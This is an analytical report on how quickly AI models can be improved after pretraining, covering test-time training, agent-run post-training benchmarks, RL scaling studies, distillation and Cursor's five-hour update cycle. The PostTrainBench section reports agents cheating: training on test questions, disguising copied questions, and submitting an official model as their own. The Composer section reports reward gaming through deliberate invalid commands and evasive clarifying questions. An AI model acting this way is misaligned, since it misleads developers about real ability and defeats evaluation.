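*J* = log E[e^(*βR*)]

Here *R* is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and *β* sets how much extra weight high scores get. When *β* is near zero, maximising *J* is equivalent to raising the average score. As *β* grows, the best attempt counts for more. A fixed *β* did not work well on every task, so the training program adjusts it during the run. The method also starts many new attempts from promising earlier solutions.

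| Problem | Best human result | Previous best AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program, running time on an A100 chip | 4,531 μs | — | 2,198 μs |
| GPU program, running time on an H100 chip | 1,371 μs | — | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
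| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | — | 0.71 |

The gains vary greatly in size. The program for the A100 ran about twice as fast as the best human entry, while the score in the AtCoder contest was only 0.01% higher. Small gains can still matter in mathematics, where a new bound may rule out whole families of approaches. Faster GPU programs could help AI development directly by making models cheaper to train and run.

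Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their results with human-made solutions, so their paper offers no comparison with human-made post-training. It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from changing the weights, since reusing earlier solutions helps even without training. They found that, with the same model and computing budget, TTT-Discover improved significantly on ThetaEvolve, a similar method that also trains during the search.

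A run could finish in less than a day. If the model generates 50 tokens a second and the longest attempts use all of the roughly 30,000 tokens available after the prompt, generating the attempts for each step takes about ten minutes. For fifty steps, that would take a little over eight hours, plus the time to score the solutions and update the weights.

The update serves only to find the solution, however, so the model can become worse at everything else without affecting the result. The method also needs a score that distinguishes slightly better solutions from slightly worse ones. A developer could use the method to speed up a GPU program, but there is no comparable score for general ability.

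Training a large model for every problem is still fairly expensive. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) tries to reduce the cost by training only a small model, which proposes what to change in a solution. A larger, frozen model then writes the new version.

### Agents that post-train small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can carry out post-training on their own. An agent gets a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, one test to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100. It gets no training data or starter code, so it has to find or make the data and write the training program, and it decides how to use the time.

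The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score. A full evaluation has 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven tests. Each run costs up to $30 for the chip, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, added roughly $25 per run.

Opus 4.6 raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions of the same models that their developers post-trained averaged 51.1%. Rank and colleagues note that the developers' post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, compared with at most ten for an agent.

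Much of the agent's gain was possible without any training. When Rank and colleagues used a simpler prompt format with a few worked examples, the unchanged base models averaged 18.1%.

Agents have improved since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 32.9% for Meta-Train, a framework that repeatedly proposes a training plan, runs it and evaluates the result, in this case with the open model GLM-5.2. The scores by subject show where the agents gained:

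| Test | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Meta-Train with GLM-5.2 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 73.4% | 87.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 29.6% | 36.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 51.8% | 71.5% |
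| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 33.3% | 70.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 32.9% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6's entire lead over the prompted base models came from function calling, in which a model writes a precisely formatted command for another program. On the other six tests combined, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the prompted models. Meta-Train had broader gains, beating the prompted models by 20 points or more in school mathematics, programming and writing, but it made no progress in competition mathematics.

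Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily. Base models often give correct answers in the wrong format, and simple fine-tuning can fix this. Approaching 50% would probably require reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or new methods.

Most agents relied on supervised fine-tuning with public datasets, some of them written by stronger models. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The results therefore mainly measure how well agents can find suitable examples and train on them.

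Agents achieved part of the gain in one hour, scoring about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve up to ten hours. More time did not always help, because agents often stopped early. When the researchers allowed 20 hours, many finished in under ten.

Agents also wasted some of their time. In one run, Opus 4.5 tried to train a model for programming on 203,000 examples and lost almost six hours when the job timed out. It then switched to 20,000 examples, later used 30,000, and raised the score from zero to 37.3%.

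In three cases, an agent's model beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a Gemma model to 89% in function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and another agent-trained model scored 91%, compared with 84% for the official one. The third win was in graduate-level science, by 33% to 31%. The agents could specialise, while Google and the other developers had to make models that were also good at conversation, programming, safety and much else, so beating an official model on one test doesn't mean that an agent can replace the team that made it.

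Another reason for caution about the function-calling results is that the part of the public dataset labelled for training contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can make mistakes.

Other agents cheated more deliberately. According to the checker, Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 12 of its 84 runs, mostly by using programming test questions. In one case it renamed functions in copied questions, apparently to hide their source. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted an official model as its own work. An agent left to improve models without supervision could produce many updates that raise a test score but add little real ability.

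Researchers have begun to train models specifically to post-train other models. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-5.3 for this task and tests it on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, under the same limit of ten hours on one H100. The paper uses a later version of PostTrainBench that leaves out function calling, the test on which Opus 4.6 had gained most.

In all of these tests, the agent trains a model much smaller than itself. Repeating the work on a large model would be affordable. A model with 400 billion active weights needs about 100 times as much compute per token as one with 4 billion, so ten GPU-hours would become about 1,000, or roughly $3,000 at the prices Rank and colleagues assume. But the same gains would be much harder to get, because a leading model already follows instructions and formats its answers correctly. The agent would have to find improvements that the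 model's developers had missed.

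## Experiments on what more reinforcement learning adds

Updates that cost a few hundred dollars mostly bring out abilities that a base model already has. A developer who hopes to skip a new pretraining run needs to know what a reinforcement learning budget hundreds or thousands of times larger would add. Experiments published since 2025 mostly suggest that there is a limit to what reinforcement learning can add. Better methods and a better base model both raise that limit, and developers usually stop training well short of what the base model could do.

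### The curve of a long run

The largest public study is ScaleRL (October 2025), by Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities. They used most of their 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They then combined the methods that worked best in a single training run of 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had used about as many GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, though on slower chips and with a much larger model.

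Every 100 steps, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate, which is the share of correct attempts, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (C_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the number of GPU-hours spent so far, *R* is the pass rate at that point, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three terms describe the shape of the curve:

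- *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited training. The whole available gain is *A* − *R*₀.
- C_mid is the midpoint. When *C* equals C_mid, the fraction is 1/2, so the model has made half of its gain.
- *B* is the steepness. With a high *B*, the model makes most of its gain within a narrow range of compute around the midpoint.

For the run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted values were *A* = 0.645, *B* = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. After 50,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / *C* is 0.218, and 0.218 to the power 1.70 is 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column assumes 80 chips, the number Khatri and colleagues give for a single run.

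| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Days on 80 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 3 |
| 10,909 | 50% | 6 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 13 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 26 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 52 |
| 200,000 | 99% | 104 |

The second half of the run cost as much as the first but added less than 5% of the total gain, which would be only about 3 percentage points even if the model had started at zero. On this evidence, reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems achieves most of its possible gain within two weeks, and a run of several months would add little.

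Early training predicted the rest of the run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. For a larger model, they predicted the results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another. A developer can compare methods with short runs and save the full budget for the best one, which could reduce the cost of finding a good update. But the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so predict later results poorly, and the researchers usually left them out of the fit.

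The equation has a ceiling built into it, so a good fit cannot prove that every kind of reinforcement learning has one. The researchers also fitted a power law, the usual equation for pretraining, to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. It predicted that the model would eventually get every attempt right, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. However, the model went over the same problems many times, and the equation with the ceiling assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. A developer who kept adding new and harder problems might see a higher ceiling.

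### What raises the ceiling

Some changes in method only help a model reach its ceiling sooner, and others move the ceiling itself. These are the fitted values for four of the runs:

| Run | Ceiling *A* | Steepness *B* | Midpoint in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
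| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger base model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer answers raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as many GPU-hours to get halfway to that ceiling. A developer who compared the two settings after a short run would have picked the one with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found several such reversals, in which the method that was ahead at a small compute budget fell behind at a large one.

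The chips that generate answers run different software from the chips that train the model, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training is sensitive to this mismatch because the correction for stale attempts divides one probability by the other. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision was one of the biggest improvements, raising the ceiling of an early version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. The formula for updating the weights also made a large difference.

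When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, though, most versions reached about the same performance ceiling at different speeds. The benefits of good methods seem to overlap, so each further refinement probably won't add several points for a developer who already uses most of them.

The larger base model, Scout, which uses 17 billion weights for each token, had the highest performance ceiling. It overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models probably differed in more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. It does suggest that reinforcement learning complements pretraining but cannot fully replace it. A developer who keeps the old base model saves months but probably accepts a lower limit on what later training can achieve.

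### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a more pessimistic argument from OpenAI's charts. A developer can improve a reasoning model's answers by training it more with reinforcement learning, or by letting it write more tokens before it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord compares how much each method helps per unit of compute, and concludes that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model's ability.

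He starts with the first generation of reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training but let them make good use of much longer answers. In his example, a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the reasoning model's answers were about 30 times longer. It did somewhat better than its predecessor at the same length, but most of the gain came from the extra length. The developer pays for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

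The announcement of o1 charted its AIME score against compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. The later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

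For the same gain, therefore, reinforcement learning needs the square of the factor by which inference would have to grow. Ord extends the comparison to pretraining with two earlier estimates, according to which 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Reinforcement learning then needs the cube of the factor for pretraining:

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Equivalent increase in inference | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
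|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 3 times | about 2 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | about 22 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

The last row matters most for the claim that training takes months, because each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by roughly 100. By these figures, a developer who wanted a gain of that size from reinforcement learning alone would have to increase its compute a millionfold. Ord thinks developers had already achieved about that increase by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly a million, which is impossible in the foreseeable future. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from cheap reinforcement learning.

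The slopes for AIME come directly from OpenAI's charts and are fairly convincing. The conversion to pretraining is much weaker, because it combines two rough estimates, one of them from a study of board games, and extrapolates over six orders of magnitude. If reinforcement learning needed the square of the pretraining factor instead of the cube, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much compute, or only 1,000 times as much if the power were 1.5.

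Part of the evidence is also circular. Ord points out that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on two tests, which would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But OpenAI has not disclosed that ratio, and GPT-5 may have improved for other reasons.

The slope for reinforcement learning could be so shallow because answers get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If length increases in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. For a model that gains the same amount from every tenfold increase in steps, the slope against compute would then be half the slope against steps. The slope against compute should get steeper once answers stop getting longer.

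An exchange rate between training and inference also assumes the two are interchangeable. Longer answers help only up to a point, and training may raise the level at which they stop helping. If a model from before reinforcement learning could not match its successor even with 100 times as many tokens, the training would have produced a gain that more inference could not. Ord would probably accept part of this, since he thinks the training's main value is making long reasoning useful.

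Finally, AIME covers only one kind of task. When a developer adds a new kind, such as operating a web browser, the first gains take relatively little compute. The millionfold increase that Ord considers impossible would apply to further gains in mathematics, while a model could still acquire many other skills at moderate cost. The overall gain would then depend more on how many good training tasks a developer can build than on how much compute it has.

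### What the first reasoning models gained

Epoch AI measured the same early gains as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. For OpenAI's models, it fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the compute used for the ordinary model.

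o1 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a test of graduate-level science questions. Estimates for several pairs of models across three science and mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the ordinary ones.

If each generation of GPT models uses a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last, a tenfold gain is half a generation on a logarithmic scale. On suitable tests, the first round of reasoning training therefore improved results about as much as half the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If those tests represent general ability, this is good evidence against reading (b), the claim that any large gain in general ability takes months.

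Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models gained little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with short, checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on, so the average gain probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work.

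Longer answers also contributed to these scores. Epoch AI compared two versions of Claude and estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If their effects multiply, each was equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in pretraining compute. Ord used Epoch AI's data on the same models and attributed most of the gain to length. Their conclusions differ partly because Epoch AI counted some of the benefit of longer answers under training. Even with extended thinking switched off, the newer Claude wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

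Epoch AI based the estimate on few models and assumed that the models in each pair share a base model. Anthropic has called the newer Claude an upgraded version of the older one, but o3, for example, may have a different base model from GPT-4o. Epoch AI also ignored other improvements in pretraining methods between models, which may have made the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

The two analyses are compatible because Epoch AI measured the gain from introducing reasoning training, while Ord estimated what it would take to repeat that gain. In 2024, a developer could get half a generation's improvement for little money, but getting the same improvement again would take far more compute or a new method.

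### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things its base model never could, or only makes it use existing abilities more reliably. If it can teach new abilities, a developer might keep improving the same base model indefinitely. Otherwise, the base model sets a limit, and going beyond it requires more pretraining or a better model to learn from. The arguments mostly rely on a measure called pass@k.

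Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Ordinary benchmark scores are pass@1. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. With large *k*, the measure therefore detects abilities that the model has but rarely uses. The ranking of two models can also reverse as *k* grows. Suppose that a test has two problems and that training makes the model much better at one of them while it forgets the other:

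| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models were better at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On a test called Minerva, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. The pattern was similar in programming and problems with images.

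With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer in mathematics by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved from a school mathematics dataset. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Guessing is unlikely to work in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could easily have written them. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to find reasoning they could already produce, but had also narrowed the range of their reasoning.

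They also found that much of this hidden ability remained unused. After training with each of six algorithms, pass@1 was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, so even if the base model sets a limit, these methods were far from reaching it.

ProRL, a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and reported that it used solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. The models that Yue and colleagues tested might not have been trained for long enough or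 on varied enough tasks.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divides the pass@1 gains of 20 released models over their starting models into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the model runs out of tokens. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when it does answer. Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems that the trained model answered wrongly in all eight.

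The balance depended on whether the starting model usually finished in time. These are the average gains in physics, in percentage points, at the answer length each model had trained with:

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model usually finished | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All 20 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models, and it never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and about five of these successes held up on further sampling or reading. Reach was small even though eight attempts is a lenient test of novelty, since a starting model that succeeds once in 50 attempts would usually fail all eight.

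One of the 20 was a later version of ProRL, and its entire gain in physics came from finishing its answers within the token limit. The original claim could still hold, because it concerned a wider mixture of tasks. But the result shows that a token limit can make a model look more capable than it is. On problems where the trained models had done better because they finished within 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

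All 20 of Yang's starting models could already reason at length, in most cases because their developers had trained them on a stronger model's reasoning. They therefore had less left to learn than an ordinary base model. Eighteen of the 20 had 7 billion weights or fewer. Nearly all of the training was in mathematics, so the physics results mainly show whether the gains carry over to another subject. In competition mathematics, reliability rose by about 8 points when the starting model usually finished its answers.

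Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a base model with 4 billion weights whose score on 120 AIME problems had been raised from 10.0% to 19.3% by reinforcement learning. They had the base model write the answers, but wherever its preferred next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

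The result fits the view that training changes how a model uses its knowledge, because the base model wrote 96% of each answer. But the remaining 4% is still about 250 tokens in an answer of about 6,200, and simple rules could not reproduce them. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain, but adding words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not supply the rest. A sampling method that makes the base model favour its most likely answers more strongly did no better on AIME than always choosing the most likely next token, so reinforcement learning seems to do more than strengthen a model's existing preferences.

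Mixing the two models also avoided some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Preserving variety this way takes a lot of computation, because both models have to run for every token, but the result suggests that narrowing is a side effect that better training might reduce.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts a base model could in theory produce any solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by strengthening the small steps that make up a long solution. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes all of them about once in a million attempts.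 If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, it completes all 20 about 36% of the time. Without learning any new step, the model can now solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly fail to solve in 1,000 attempts.

Such gains require easier problems along the way, because a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score if it never succeeds. Yang tried to help an 8-billion-weight model learn from problems it almost never solved by giving it their physical set-up. In a small run, this did not clearly improve its results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which training worked best on problems near the edge of a model's competence, which it had neither mastered nor found impossible. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based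 LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar current consensus that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

A series of updates could in principle make progressively harder problems learnable, but nobody has shown publicly how far this can go. None of these comparisons used a model near the size of the leading ones, and most used far less reinforcement learning than those models receive.

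Reliability may matter more than new knowledge in determining whether an update can substitute for a new model. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct answer, and many tasks in AI research have no easy test. Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks, as the 20-step example shows. Evidence that reinforcement learning rarely adds new knowledge is therefore only weak evidence that its gains are unimportant, though it is stronger evidence that a developer will eventually need a new base model.

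### Further training on a heavily trained base

When a model lacks knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot supply, a developer can continue pretraining it on new text. This is much cheaper than pretraining a new model, but it may work less well on a model that has already been trained on a lot of text. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested this with more than 450 training runs on small language models.

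They pretrained base models on general text for *D*₁ tokens, then trained them for another *D*₂ tokens. In some runs the new text was computer code or mathematics. In others they enlarged the model, for instance by copying its layers, and continued with general text. They measured the loss, where lower is better, and found that this equation fitted best:

loss = *E* + *K* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ log *D*₁)

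*E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and *K* and the three *α*s are positive constants. More pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, through *D*₁^(−*α*₁), but it also brings the exponent on *D*₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less.

The size of the second effect depends on the constants. The researchers mention 10¹⁷ tokens as an example of the point where the exponent would reach zero and further training would stop helping. The exponent falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in *D*₁, so in that example it would be a third smaller for a base trained on 10 trillion tokens than for one trained on 100 billion. If the two exponents were 0.04 and 0.06, for example, cutting the removable part of the loss by 10% would take about 14 times as much second-stage text for the first base and about 6 times as much for the second.

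This example applies the equation far beyond the range of the experiments, which used models with 15 million to 1 billion weights and a pretraining dataset of 368 billion tokens. The equation also predicts that a heavily trained base model should eventually become a worse starting point than a lightly trained one. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover but could not clearly observe it. Within the range they could measure reliably, a well-trained base model was still the better starting point.

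The comparison with training from scratch bears more directly on whether updates can replace a new pretraining run. The researchers doubled a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights and continued training it. Reusing the old weights saved time early on, when the enlarged model was ahead of a new model of the same size, but with enough further tokens the new model overtook it.

Liew and Kato's equation is relevant to mid-training, which works in the same way as their second stage, but it does not directly describe the returns from reinforcement learning, which they did not test. If the effect holds for large models, a developer can use mid-training to keep a base model useful for longer, but each round should improve the model less than the same amount of text would have improved a less heavily trained one.

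### On-policy distillation

A model can acquire a new ability from another model without repeating the search that produced it. In ordinary distillation, the developer fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. This seems to widen what the student can do. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers solved more problems than its base at every value of *k* they tested.

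A weakness of ordinary distillation is that the student learns to continue the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, it may be in a situation that none of the training examples covered.

On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write the answers, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads each answer and calculates how probable it would have found every token. A common way to score a token is:

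score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The score is negative when the student gave the token a higher probability than the teacher did. Training makes such tokens less likely, which moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour. When the two models assign the same probabilities, every score is zero and the student can learn nothing more from that teacher.

The saving comes from giving the student a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer. The student can also learn from problems it never solves, because the teacher can identify where an answer went wrong.

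If the teacher and student are the same size, each token takes 10 FLOP per active weight, the same as in reinforcement learning with a reference copy, because the teacher processes the tokens in place of the reference copy. The method therefore uses less compute only if the student needs fewer tokens, which is likely because the feedback is much richer. If the example model with 40 billion weights needed 50,000 answers of 10,000 tokens instead of a million, the update would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixteenth of the figure for its reinforcement learning run. A much larger teacher would reduce the saving.

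On-policy distillation can also shorten the elapsed time. The teacher can score an unfinished answer, so training does not have to wait for the longest answers or a final result. A developer could train several specialist models with reinforcement learning in parallel, then combine their abilities in one student. DeepSeek did something similar for V3.2, although its specialists generated examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

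On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer always has for its own models but often lacks for a competitor's. It also needs a teacher that is better than the student at the task. A company can use the method to spread an improvement quickly across its models, or to transfer it to a smaller and cheaper one, but some model must first improve by another method.

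## How often models in use are updated

Cursor releases new weights for its Composer models, which programmers are already using, as often as every five hours. The models work as agents in Cursor's programming tool, where they read, edit and run a user's code. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the tool became Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). At one update every five hours, Cursor could release more than 400 updates during a three-month pretraining run, but each update seems to change the model only slightly.

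### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle as follows:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates a change to all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint to make sure that it has not become noticeably worse.
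5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

Cursor does most of its reinforcement learning in simulated programming environments, where the user is the hardest part to imitate. Training on real user sessions avoids that problem, but their signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Frequent updates keep the data from becoming outdated.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, the cycle produced these changes:

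| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency, the time users wait | −10.3% |

These figures are more convincing than a similar gain on a benchmark because they come from real work. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the test ran or how many updates produced the gains. As many as 33 updates can fit in a single week, so the gain per update could be tiny. The largest change is in speed, and a better manner could explain some of the drop in complaints, so the results are weak evidence that Composer can now solve harder problems.

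Simulated training updates the weights much more often than real-time training. One training step for Composer 2 took 5 to 15 minutes, says Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs Composer during training, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. At that rate, simulated training takes 20 to 60 steps in five hours, while real-time training may take only one, though probably a larger one. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls the real-time method "pretty inefficient" currently, because chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new data.

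A simulation can also run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real user's request produces only one. And a model has to be fairly good before people will use it enough to provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches its models reasoning and tool use in simulation, then refines them with feedback from real users.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. In one case, Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to read a file or run a program. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

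In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking them, and the editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

This makes the gain in lasting edits harder to interpret. An agent that attempts only safe edits will have more of them survive, even if it has become less useful. A test that compares each checkpoint with the one before could also miss this kind of drift, because each change might be too small to notice.

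Jackson and colleagues argue that users are harder to fool than a simulation because they want their work done and complain when it isn't. That seems right for obvious failures, but less so for code with a hidden flaw, which a user may keep for months.

### Where the time goes

The delay before an update reaches users has five parts:

update time = gathering data + computing the change + copying the weights + testing + release

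In simulated training, a developer can overlap the first three steps. Cursor has to do most of them in sequence in its real-time cycle, because it wants feedback on the latest checkpoint.

Composer usually receives a user's feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but only because most tasks are short. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work. Cassano says Cursor is shortening the cycle for now but will have to lengthen it as tasks get longer.

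If a task took a week, a cycle that used only feedback on the current model would take at least a week too. Cursor could still release a checkpoint every five hours, but the feedback would be on a model about 34 versions old. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they limited this lag to 8 updates, although their updates were probably much smaller than Cursor's.

**Computing the change.** Users' sessions have already generated the text, so Cursor only has to train on it. Training a model the size of Composer 2, with 32 billion active weights, on 5 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 670 GPU-hours at the speed assumed in the worked example, or 40 minutes on 1,000 chips. Cassano says that Cursor has tens of thousands of chips, so computing the change probably takes a small part of the five hours.

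**Copying the weights.** Every update involves sending new weights from the chips that train the model to the ones that run it. Engineers have made this much faster in 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reports in *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) that it can update a model with a trillion weights across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a method in which chips send weights directly to one another, and Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports the shortest time of the three:

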